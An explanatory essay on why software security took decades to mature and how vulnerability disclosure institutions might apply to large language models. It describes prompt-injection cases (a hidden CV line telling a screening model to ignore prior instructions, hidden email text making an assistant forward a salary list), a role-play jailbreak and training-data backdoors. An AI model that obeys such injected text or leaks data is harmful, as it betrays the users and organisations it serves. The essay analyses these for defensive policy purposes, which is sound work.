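# Why software security took decades to mature, and what large language models would need

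## Software flaws, language models and the institutions that deal with them

Software security is the work of preventing, finding and repairing weaknesses that let someone make a program do what its owner has forbidden, such as showing one customer's records to another. Institutions grew up around this work between about 1970 and 2020. Governments wrote guidance, universities studied attacks and defences, and software companies set up security teams. All three came to share ways of reporting, naming, scoring and repairing weaknesses.

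Large language models (LLMs) are a newer technology. They are neural networks trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Companies build LLMs into chatbots, coding tools and agents, which also fail, with or without an attacker. The response to these failures is haphazard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys twelve systems for reporting such problems and proposes a new one. It describes experienced researchers who do not know where to send a report, and discoveries that end up on social media instead.

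### Vulnerabilities, flaws, incidents and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security policy. The policy can be explicit or implicit, according to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, published by CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors since 1988. Whether a weakness exists depends on the policy, so the same code may work as intended when it shows strangers a price list but be vulnerable when it shows them a medical file. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), which govern the public list of known vulnerabilities, also require that someone be able to exploit the weakness and so damage confidentiality (unauthorised people read the data), integrity (unauthorised people change it) or availability (authorised people cannot reach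 it).

Longpre and colleagues apply a broader term, "flaw", to AI systems. It means any condition or behaviour that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malicious intent. A chatbot that tells patients to take double the proper dose of a medicine has a flaw even if nobody has attacked it. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred, such as a patient taking the double dose. The vocabulary is not yet settled. Their glossary defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and the only difference is that safety engineers use one word and security professionals the other.

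A patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability.

### One vulnerability from finder to customer

Several thousand small shops run a hypothetical invoicing program called Quillbill on their own servers. A security researcher installs a copy, enters two made-up customers and logs in as one of them. The web address of that customer's invoice ends in 1041. When the researcher changes it to 1042, the other customer's invoice appears. The program checks that visitors have logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs.

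In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives vendors advice on receiving such reports in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and partner organisations in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. CISA recommends that vendors put a contact address in a file called security.txt on their website and publish a policy on what researchers may test and what a report should contain. The policy should also offer safe harbor, a promise not to take good-faith researchers to court, because researchers have faced threats for this kind of work. CISA suggests that the vendor reply within two or three business days. If nobody replies, the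 researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The vendor's product security team reproduces the problem and decides how urgent it is. Some reports fail at this step because they leave out what the team needs to reproduce the problem or describe something the vendor already knows. This one passes. The patch is a few lines of code that compare the invoice's owner with the logged-in user. The vendor sends it to the researcher, who confirms that it works. The developers look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and find it on the page for delivery notes.

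The vulnerability also gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each known software vulnerability one identifier, of the form CVE-2026 followed by a serial number. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and the authority closest to the product, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to do so. Quillbill's vendor is too small to be a numbering authority, but it can ask MITRE, a non-profit corporation that acts as a numbering authority of last resort. MITRE will also accept a request from the researcher if the vendor refuses to make one or she cannot reach the vendor.

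The vulnerability then gets a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Here the attacker works over the network, meets no special obstacle, needs an ordinary login but nobody else's help, and can read a great deal of data without changing it or blocking access to it. Version 3.1 of CVSS rates that combination 6.5, a medium score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then lists the entry. Until recently its operator, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), aimed to add its own score and a list of affected products to every entry. Since 15 April 2026, it has done this promptly only for entries that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026), so an entry for a program as obscure as Quillbill would probably have to wait.

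On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch and publishes an advisory, and the researcher publishes her own account. The CVE entry must follow within 72 hours of the identifier's disclosure. Both the shops and thieves now know about the vulnerability, so every shop that has not installed the patch is easier to rob than it was the day before. CERT/CC treats installing patches as a separate discipline, vulnerability management, which begins when disclosure ends. If the vendor had run Quillbill as an online service on its own servers, one change by the vendor would have protected all the shops without their having to install anything.

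The institutions along this path fall into four groups, with some overlap. Government guidance includes CISA's advice and NIST's database, and binding requirements back some of the advice. US federal civilian agencies must publish disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of suppliers. Company practice is what the vendor's security team does before release and after a report. Vulnerability disclosure covers the reporting policy, the coordinator, the identifier and the score. Academic research hardly appears in the story because its contributions, testing methods and design principles, came long before. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out one of those principles, that a system must check every access to every object for authority, which is the check Quillbill's programmers left out.

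The path also assumes that people can repair vulnerabilities as fast as other people find them. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) passes on a warning from the cybersecurity policy specialist Melissa Hathaway that AI models now find exploitable vulnerabilities on their own, at a speed and scale that call for automated repair. This strains the software institutions, and would do so even if language models had no flaws themselves.

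### How a language model reaches its users

Training produces weights, a very large file of numbers that determine which token the model predicts next. The company that trains the model is its developer. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and accept requests over the internet, or publish the file so that anyone can run a copy. The deployer builds the model into a product or a business process. One company can be both. Anthropic, for example, trains the model Claude and offers it as a chatbot on its website. When the code editor Cursor offers Claude to programmers, the developer and the deployer are different companies.

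The deployer can contribute as little as one sentence to the model's input. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison described a working translation service whose input was a fixed sentence asking for a translation into Spanish, followed by whatever the user had typed. Later products add much more, such as pages of instructions, company documents and search results, but the model still receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens.

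A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, the deployer connects it to tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back into the model's input. An agent is a system in which an LLM repeats this cycle towards a goal without waiting for a person to approve each step.

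Quillbill had one vendor, one version number and one patch. The source of a flaw in an LLM is harder to find. If an agent sends a customer's details to a stranger, the cause could be the weights, the deployer's instructions, a tool with more access than it needs, or some combination that no single company has tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel the reporter used to access it, and the reporter's location, since local laws differ. Most of the twelve systems in the survey ask for the model's name at most, and leave the other details to free text or don't ask for them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also point out, in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, that a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology.

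### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers and deployers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they use filters, access limits and monitoring as further safeguards against harmful use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a schoolboy a cruel poem about a classmate, but write one when he asks for a scene from a play in which a villain recites a cruel poem about a character with the classmate's name.

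A prompt injection is text from a third party that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses an LLM to judge whether applicants' CVs meet a job's requirements. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one text, so it may follow the hidden line instead of the recruiter's instructions.

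The schoolboy uses the system himself and attacks rules set by the developer or the deployer. The applicant never touches the recruiter's system, and the victim is the recruiter who is using it. Safeguards against harmful content do little to protect the recruiter, because approving a CV is not harmful in itself. The attacker's potential gain depends on what the deployer has connected to the model. If the system only scores CVs, the attacker can gain an undeserved interview. If the model can call tools, David C warns that the deployer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

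The term "prompt injection" is used inconsistently, which affects how to read statistics about it. Willison coined it for a case in which the malicious text came from a translation service's own user; David C calls injection through a CV "indirect". By March 2024 Willison (2024) was complaining that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The short note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. But two widely used catalogues of attacks on AI systems, OWASP's top ten for LLMs and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as the security company Pillar Security notes. A count of "prompt injections" may therefore include many jailbreaks that fail Willison's test.

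### Dates from 1970 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1970 | A US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reports on security in shared computers |
| February 1973 | Saltzer lists the repaired security bugs of Multics, an early time-sharing system |
| September 1975 | Saltzer and Schroeder publish their design principles for protecting information |
| November 1988 | The Morris worm spreads across the early internet; Carnegie Mellon sets up CERT/CC in response |
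| September 1999 | CVE opens to the public |
| January 2002 | A memo from Bill Gates tells Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features |
| 2005 | NVD and the first version of CVSS appear |
| October 2018 | The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, reaches its second edition |
| September 2020 | CISA orders US federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies |
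| April 2022 | The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the security.txt format |
| September 2022 | Willison names prompt injection |
| October 2024 | The European Union adopts the Cyber Resilience Act |
| April 2026 | NIST gives up its aim of analysing every CVE entry |
| 1 July 2026 | FLARE-AI, a shared form for reporting AI flaws, opens as a demo |
| 15 July 2026 | CISA and its partners publish their guide to working with researchers |

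CERT/CC was founded eighteen years after the Ware report, and it took another seventeen years for software vulnerabilities to have both a common naming system and a common scoring system. Progress on language models looks fast by comparison, with less than four years between the naming of prompt injection and FLARE-AI. But FLARE-AI is a demo, and still far from being an institution like CERT/CC. When it launched, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

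Why did software security take so long to mature, when the rule that would have kept Quillbill's invoices apart was in print by 1975? Which of the institutions eventually built to deal with software flaws will also work for a language model, where one flaw may have several owners, and the attacker may be the user or a stranger, or there may be no attacker?

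## Why known remedies took decades to spread

Programmers kept writing buffer overflows and SQL injection flaws, two of the most damaging kinds of vulnerability, long after others had published ways to prevent them. A report for the US Air Force described the buffer overflow in 1972, and an article in a hackers' magazine described SQL injection and its remedy in 1998. Both were still on the standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses in December 2025. Possible causes of the delay are ignorance, weak incentives, the amount of old code, a lack of measurement, and attacks that too few people saw.

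### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as 20 bytes for a name. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, nothing automatically stops a program from copying 200 bytes into that space. The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. On the stack, the part of memory that holds a function's working data, this can include the return address, the location of the instruction the program will run when the function ends. An attacker who sends input of the right length can replace it with the address of instructions hidden in the same input. The program then runs those instructions with its own privileges. Cowan, Wagle and colleagues explain in *Buffer Overflows* that attackers typically target programs with administrator's rights because these give them control of the whole machine.

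The 1972 report by James P. Anderson already described the essentials of the buffer overflow attack. Shostack, in *Buffer Overflows and History*, quotes its account of code that fails to check addresses, which lets a user overwrite part of the operating system and "seize control of the machine". Sixteen years later, the Morris worm spread through code that Zappala (2018), in *Buffer Overflow*, reduces to two lines. One reserves a buffer, and the other fills it using a function that never checks the length of its input. Public instructions for the attack came in 1996, when Levy, writing as Aleph One, published *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* in the magazine *Phrack*.

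Shostack blames secrecy for part of the delay. In his view, the open discussion that Levy started led to the defences now built into compilers and operating systems. A compiler can place a known value, called a canary, in front of the return address and make the program stop if that value has changed. An operating system can put data at random locations so that an attacker doesn't know which address to write. It can also block instructions from running in memory meant for data. These defences make an overflow harder to exploit but don't remove it.

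The known remedies also reduced performance or were expensive to apply. According to *Buffer Overflows*, many older computers kept data areas non-executable, but designers later gave this up to improve performance. The same paper calls writing correct code "a laudable but highly expensive proposition". It gives the example of lprm, a small printing utility in which someone found an overflow even after an audit had looked for such bugs.

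A more thorough remedy is a memory-safe language, which does not let ordinary code write outside a buffer. Java is one, but operating systems need lower-level control than Java gives. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes how Google turned to Rust, a newer language that offers this control without many of the risks of C and C++. Memory-safety errors, which include overflows and the use of memory after a program has released it, made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, according to Google (2024). Their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 such vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in a recent year.

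Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found only one in roughly five million lines of Rust, and had caught it before release. One case is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if the Rust code contained another hundred, its density would still be about one-fiftieth that of the C and C++ code.

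Few organisations have gone as far. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of error that lead to vulnerabilities. Writing outside a buffer's bounds ranks fifth, and three more specific kinds of buffer overflow rank eleventh, fourteenth and sixteenth.

### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) describes a page that looks up the owner of a phone number. The website's program adds whatever the visitor types to the end of a command that asks for the rows with that number. A visitor who types 5551212 gets a name, but one who types a second SQL command after the number also gets the contents of another table. This works because the database receives one line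 of text, with nothing to mark which part the visitor typed.

Some of Microsoft's web software already had a partial defence. It doubled every quotation mark a visitor typed, so that nobody could end a piece of text early and start a new command. But SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers, so the phone number page was still open to attack. The article's preferred advice was to pass the visitor's input as parameters. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the value for the gap separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it reads the value, so it treats any SQL in the value as data. This works for all values, but not for the names of tables or columns, so where visitors can choose one, the programmer has to check their choice against a fixed list.

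This remedy needed no new language and no faster computers. It takes about as much typing as the dangerous version.

Ignorance explains the first few years well. When a colleague of rain.forest.puppy reported the problem to Microsoft, the company replied, according to the article, that it was not a problem. Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* attributed the spread of the weakness to "a lack of understanding, or even a complete ignorance of this problem". An eWeek columnist admitted to writing such code and asked who had known better at the time. But knowledge was spreading. In February 2000, *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave a full account of a break-in at a real website by this method.

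A quarter of a century later, ignorance is a weaker excuse for SQL injection. It ranked second on MITRE's 2025 list of software weaknesses, up from third the year before. It was sixth on the 2019 list, which Security Magazine reproduces. The rise does not prove that programmers are making the mistake more often, because a weakness can also climb the list when others become rarer. GCVE's public database entry *CWE-89* links 28,869 vulnerabilities to SQL injection.

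Part of the explanation may be that many people who write code today don't know remedies the profession has known for decades. Plugins for the website software WordPress, for example, often come from individuals or tiny firms, and each new author has to learn about SQL injection. According to The Stack, Patchstack, a company that specialises in these plugins, assigned 7,007 CVE identifiers in 2025, more than any other authority. Microsoft came sixth. Patchstack's total partly reflects how hard people search these plugins for flaws.

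### Why a vendor may leave a flaw in place

Some vendors know about a weakness and ship the product anyway, which ignorance cannot explain. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that insecurity is due to bad incentives at least as much as to bad technology. (He is not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 report.) His argument has three premises.

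One reason known remedies spread slowly is that buyers cannot see how secure a product is. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a vendor that spends more on security cannot charge more for it if customers can't tell its product from a careless rival's.

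The next premise is that the losses fall on other people. Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, and they had much less fraud. Other differences between the countries may have played a part, but because the European banks spent more, it is hard to argue that they simply lacked money or technology.

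The last premise is that being first to market is profitable. Software is more useful when more people use it, costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy, and is hard to replace. Markets with these traits tend to produce one dominant firm, so firms gain more from speed than from quality. Anderson describes the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational. Strict security can also drive away the outside developers whose applications make a platform attractive, because it makes their work harder.

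Quillbill, the hypothetical invoicing program, shows how the premises work together. Suppose 5,000 shops will use it, and the vendor discovers before release that many pages fail to check who owns an invoice. Repairing them would cost $60,000 and delay the release by three months. In that time a rival would win 200 customers, each worth $600 to the vendor, so the delay would cost another $120,000.

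If the vendor leaves the flaw in, each shop has a 2% chance of a theft in the following year, with an average loss of $4,000. That makes 100 thefts and $400,000 in losses. Most victims never find out how the thieves got in, but suppose 25 of them do and leave the vendor.

| | Repair before release | Leave the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of repair | $60,000 | $0 |
| Customers lost by the vendor | $120,000 | $15,000 |
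| Total cost to the vendor | $180,000 | $15,000 |
| Losses to the shops from theft | $0 | $400,000 |

The vendor saves $165,000 by leaving in place a flaw that costs its customers $400,000. The flaw costs the average shop $80, so the shops would pay an extra $36 each, enough to cover the $180,000 repair. But they can't check whether the vendor has done the work, and a rival could make the same promise without doing it. The economic case for software liability is that if the vendor had to bear half the shops' losses, leaving the flaw would cost it $215,000, so the vendor would choose the repair.

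The argument also helps to explain SQL injection. The remedy takes little work, but an author who gains nothing from it has little reason to spend even an hour on it. The argument fits the Android case too, where the vendor's and customer's interests did align because the safer language saved developers work. Google's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

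### Old code, and whether searching it helps

Even a vendor with perfect incentives inherits old code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter measured how much this matters in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. Their baseline was version 2.3, from May 1998, and they collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years by the project itself and four public databases. After merging closely related reports, they had 140 vulnerabilities. They then searched the project's source code archive by hand to find when each one entered the code and when it was fixed.

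Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the baseline version, but at least 61% of the lines in the final version also dated from the baseline. Old code therefore had roughly its proportional share of vulnerabilities. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the baseline's vulnerabilities. This figure is a lower bound because it excludes vulnerabilities that remain undiscovered.

The study also bore on a dispute about whether finding vulnerabilities makes software safer. Rescorla had argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, commented that if the rate was constant, the supply of security bugs was practically inexhaustible and patching would make little headway. In OpenBSD, however, reports of baseline vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the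 first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that 67.6% of them had been found by the end.

That is decent evidence for OpenBSD, but as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, vulnerability reports don't record how hard people were looking. Fewer reports could mean fewer vulnerabilities or fewer searchers. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, since Rescorla had found no convincing decline in three of the four systems he examined. Later work still mostly supports Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, though newer code was not necessarily safer when first written. Google found that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities kept falling even while most of its code was still in unsafe languages. It seems a vendor can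 get much of the benefit of rewriting everything in a safe language by using one for new code and letting the old code mature.

Reducing the number of vulnerabilities does not necessarily stop an attacker, who needs only one. Ross Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, but his assumptions yield the lower figures, which strengthen his point.) One solution he suggests is to remove many bugs with a single fix, such as a new compiler that eliminates stack overflows. CISA similarly wants software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source, so that less of the burden falls on defenders (Zorz, 2026, *CISA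 review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*).

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's AI model found a vulnerability that had survived in OpenBSD for 27 years. It was in the code for TCP, a protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. The receiving computer can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could give a start about two billion positions away, which made the arithmetic overflow, so the same number counted as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crashed.

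The search took about a thousand runs of the model, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. OpenBSD issued a patch on 25 March (OpenBSD 2026). According to Plura in *OpenBSD 7.9*, the repair took three lines, OpenBSD classed it as a reliability fix, and the crash had probably never occurred in practice.

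This vulnerability entered OpenBSD about six months after Ozment and Schechter's baseline. It was present for most of the period they studied, but it was not among the 140 vulnerabilities they counted because nobody had reported it. Weak incentives are a poor explanation, since OpenBSD's developers wanted to find such bugs. Triggering this one required such an unlikely combination of conditions that neither human reviewers nor random testing had found it.

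The same model also found a stack overflow in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and this case is closer to the story of buffer overflows. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, MIT repaired its copy of the same code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the code without the repair in 2008 and left it that way until March 2026. If that history is right, FreeBSD's copy remained vulnerable for almost two decades after MIT had a remedy.

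### Missing numbers and unseen attacks

For a long time nobody could say which mistakes mattered most. In the 1990s, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues documented 50 flaws from widely scattered publications in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, but warned that these were not a valid statistical sample. CVE began numbering vulnerabilities in 1999, but there was no public catalogue of the underlying mistakes until CWE appeared in 2006, as MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* recounts. Without such records, managers could not show what money spent on preventing overflows would buy. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) makes the general point that people cannot manage risks better until they can measure them better.

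Measurement helps organisations that already have a reason to act, but it is not enough by itself. Google counted its memory-safety vulnerabilities and switched its new code to memory-safe languages, and the count fell. SQL injection is still common, even though it has had a name, a CWE number and a place near the top of vulnerability rankings for years.

The same goes for visible attacks. Between 1972 and 1988, a vendor could reasonably doubt that anyone would ever use a buffer overflow against its customers. The Morris worm should have ended that doubt, but it did not make security visible to buyers or move the losses onto vendors. More than a decade later, Cowan and colleagues could still call the buffer overflow the "vulnerability of the decade" in the title of their paper. Microsoft changed course only in 2002, after further attacks hit its own customers.

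Of the five causes, weak incentives explain the most. Incentives explain why developers neglected an easy remedy for SQL injection, and why a remedy that required a lot of work spread quickly through Android once it saved its developers time. Old code explains why improvement is slow even where people want to fix it. Ignorance matters most in the early years and among newcomers.

### The same causes in language models

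Language models have much the same incentive problem. A recruiter choosing between two products that screen CVs cannot tell which is more likely to follow an instruction hidden in a CV, even by inspecting the weights. If the product recommends the wrong applicant, the recruiter and the better candidates bear the loss. A language model is expensive to train and cheap to copy, one of the features Anderson links to the rush to be first. Lock-in may be weaker than it was for operating systems. A deployer that sends text to a developer's model over the internet can often switch to a competitor's, and the threat of losing customers gives developers some reason to care about security.

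Security measurement for large language models is roughly where it was for software before 2006. MITRE has an AI working group to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI-related weaknesses, according to its *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*. Loose use of the term "prompt injection" makes counting even harder.

Attacks differ in how visible they are. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot knows immediately that the attack worked and may post the result. A recruiter who invites the applicant with the hidden line to an interview has no reason to suspect an attack, and so never reports one.

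Old code is a smaller obstacle for language models than for other software, because a developer that runs a model on its own machines can replace it for every user at once. This doesn't work for published weights, since people can keep using their copies for as long as they like. The ordinary software around a model also becomes outdated like any other software.

Ignorance is the weakest of the five explanations. Twenty-four years passed between the Anderson report and a public recipe for exploiting buffer overflows, whereas Willison described prompt injection publicly in 2022, before most of today's agents existed. But readers of the 1998 article on SQL injection learned of the problem and a complete remedy at the same time, while prompt injection still has no remedy like the parameterised query.

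## What counts as a vulnerability in a language model

Quillbill, the invoicing program that showed customers each other's invoices, clearly had a vulnerability. It broke the security policy that customers see only their own invoices. The defect was in a particular piece of code. Anyone could reproduce it by changing 1041 to 1042, and the vendor owned the code and could repair it.

Vulnerabilities in ordinary software do not always meet all four conditions. Some bugs appear only when two operations coincide, and a tester may need hundreds of attempts to trigger one. Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, numbering authorities were to assign identifiers whether or not a fix existed, even for products that no longer received fixes. Only the broken security policy is essential to a vulnerability. The other three conditions matter because a report is of little use if nobody can find the cause, reproduce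 the problem or fix it.

### Four cases

| Case | Broken security policy | Defect in a known place | Reproducible | Owner who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model file runs code when someone loads it | Yes | Yes, in the loading software | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant leak data | Yes | Disputed | Some of the time | Several, each with part of the remedy |
| A user talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer | Usually not | Rarely | Some of the time | Yes, unless the weights are public |
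| A chatbot invents a legal citation | No | No | Unpredictably | In part |

Vulnerabilities are easy to identify when they involve the model file. A model's weights are numbers, but many developers have saved them in pickle, a Python format that also stores instructions for rebuilding the data. An attacker can add other instructions, and the computer that opens the file will run them. In February 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer reported that Flair, a language-processing library, loaded models with a protective setting called weights_only switched off. The defect is one setting in one function, the attack works every time, and Flair's maintainers can change the setting. The attack doesn't depend on the language model itself and would work even if the weights were meaningless.

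Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can read a manager's mailbox and send messages. A stranger emails the manager and includes a line in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the latest salary list. The manager asks for a summary of the day's post, and the assistant forwards the list. This plainly breaks confidentiality, but people can disagree about where the defect is. The model followed an instruction in text that it should have treated as data. The deployer put the email into the same input as the manager's request and let the assistant send messages without approval. The same attack may fail when repeated, because most products choose the model's tokens partly at random, so a tester might report that it worked 30 times in 100. The developer can train the model to resist such text, and the deployer can require approval for outgoing messages,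 but neither controls the whole system.

CVE includes such cases despite these difficulties. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists one from GitLab, a platform where companies store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private task. The entry gives the affected versions, starting with 16.0, and the releases that fixed the flaw, just as an entry for Quillbill would.

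The forbidden answer is harder to fit into CVE's definition of a vulnerability. The schoolboy who gets his cruel poem breaks a content policy, but he has not read, altered or blocked access to anyone's data, as the definition requires. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, also advise against treating a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule covers software in general, but it fits refusal training and filters fairly well. The exception would apply to a filter that reads only the first 10,000 characters of a message. A user who puts the forbidden request after that point exploits an ordinary bug, which a programmer can find and fix.

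A developer could still choose to call jailbreaks vulnerabilities. Under the same rules, when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, numbering authorities should agree. But OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers (OpenAI, 2025) excludes both jailbreaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

A chatbot hallucinates when a lawyer asks it for precedents on late delivery and it supplies a convincing case name, court and year for a judgment that no court ever gave. Nobody attacked the chatbot or gained access to anything. The same process produces correct citations, so there is no defective line of code to repair. If the lawyer asks again, the chatbot may invent a different case or cite a real one. The developer can train the model to invent less, and the deployer can check each citation against a database of judgments.

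However, made-up information can become a security problem. If a coding assistant keeps recommending a software library that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it. This is the same kind of error as the false citation, but it can give an attacker access to people's computers.

### Judging by the outcome or by the remedy

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe two views of such cases in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. On the outcome-oriented view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability, whether it exploits a database or a language model. On the rival view, AI vulnerabilities are special because attackers exploit rules that the system has inferred from data, and traditional accounts of what attackers can do leave out such rules.

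The outcome-oriented view has the advantage of matching the concerns of victims, who care that the salary list leaked, not how. It also agrees with the CVE Program's 2024 rules, which forbid a numbering authority from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses AI. But classifying a leak as a vulnerability does not determine which company should act.

NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE identifiers belong to the applications that use a model and the frameworks that load and run it, and almost never to the model itself. It sorts the identifiers that people propose for models into three kinds. Some describe bugs in the surrounding software. Some describe tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly address by checking where files came from. The rest describe statistical behaviour common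 to all models, such as memorising data or being susceptible to hostile inputs.

NVIDIA then asks two questions about any proposed identifier. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

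Judging vulnerabilities by intended function excludes too much. NVIDIA observes that a jailbroken model applies its parameters as trained, but a model does this whenever it produces output. A C program with a buffer overflow also executes its instructions as written, yet people call the overflow a vulnerability because the program does something its owner has forbidden.

A better test is whether reporting the flaw would be useful. Users could not act on a CVE entry saying that a certain model can be jailbroken, since they could expect the same of any model they switched to.

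Memorised training data is the hardest case for NVIDIA's position. If a model outputs a stranger's medical record, it breaches confidentiality, and the record is stored in the weights. NVIDIA considers this expected behaviour that the surrounding system should control, for example by monitoring queries. That can work while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, but anyone who has downloaded them can query the model without monitoring.

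NVIDIA allows one exception, for models in which an attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. The poisoned weights are a particular file that people can identify and avoid, so an identifier may help. The CVE Program's current rules also permit this, since a product that someone has modified to be malicious may count as vulnerable.

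NVIDIA bases its argument about prompt injection on a comparison with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies with the application that passes it commands from an untrusted user. The comparison is imperfect because an application built on a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query.

Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, when several products are vulnerable because of something they all use, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that thing. If there is no secure way, they share one identifier. If the numbering authority is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers. The office assistant can be secure if it never sends anything without the manager's approval. Anyone who accepts this as a way to use the model will blame the application, as NVIDIA does. But if the purpose of an assistant is to read the post and act on it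 unsupervised, there is no secure way to use the model, and the common cause is in the models. While this remains uncertain, the default of separate identifiers favours NVIDIA's view.

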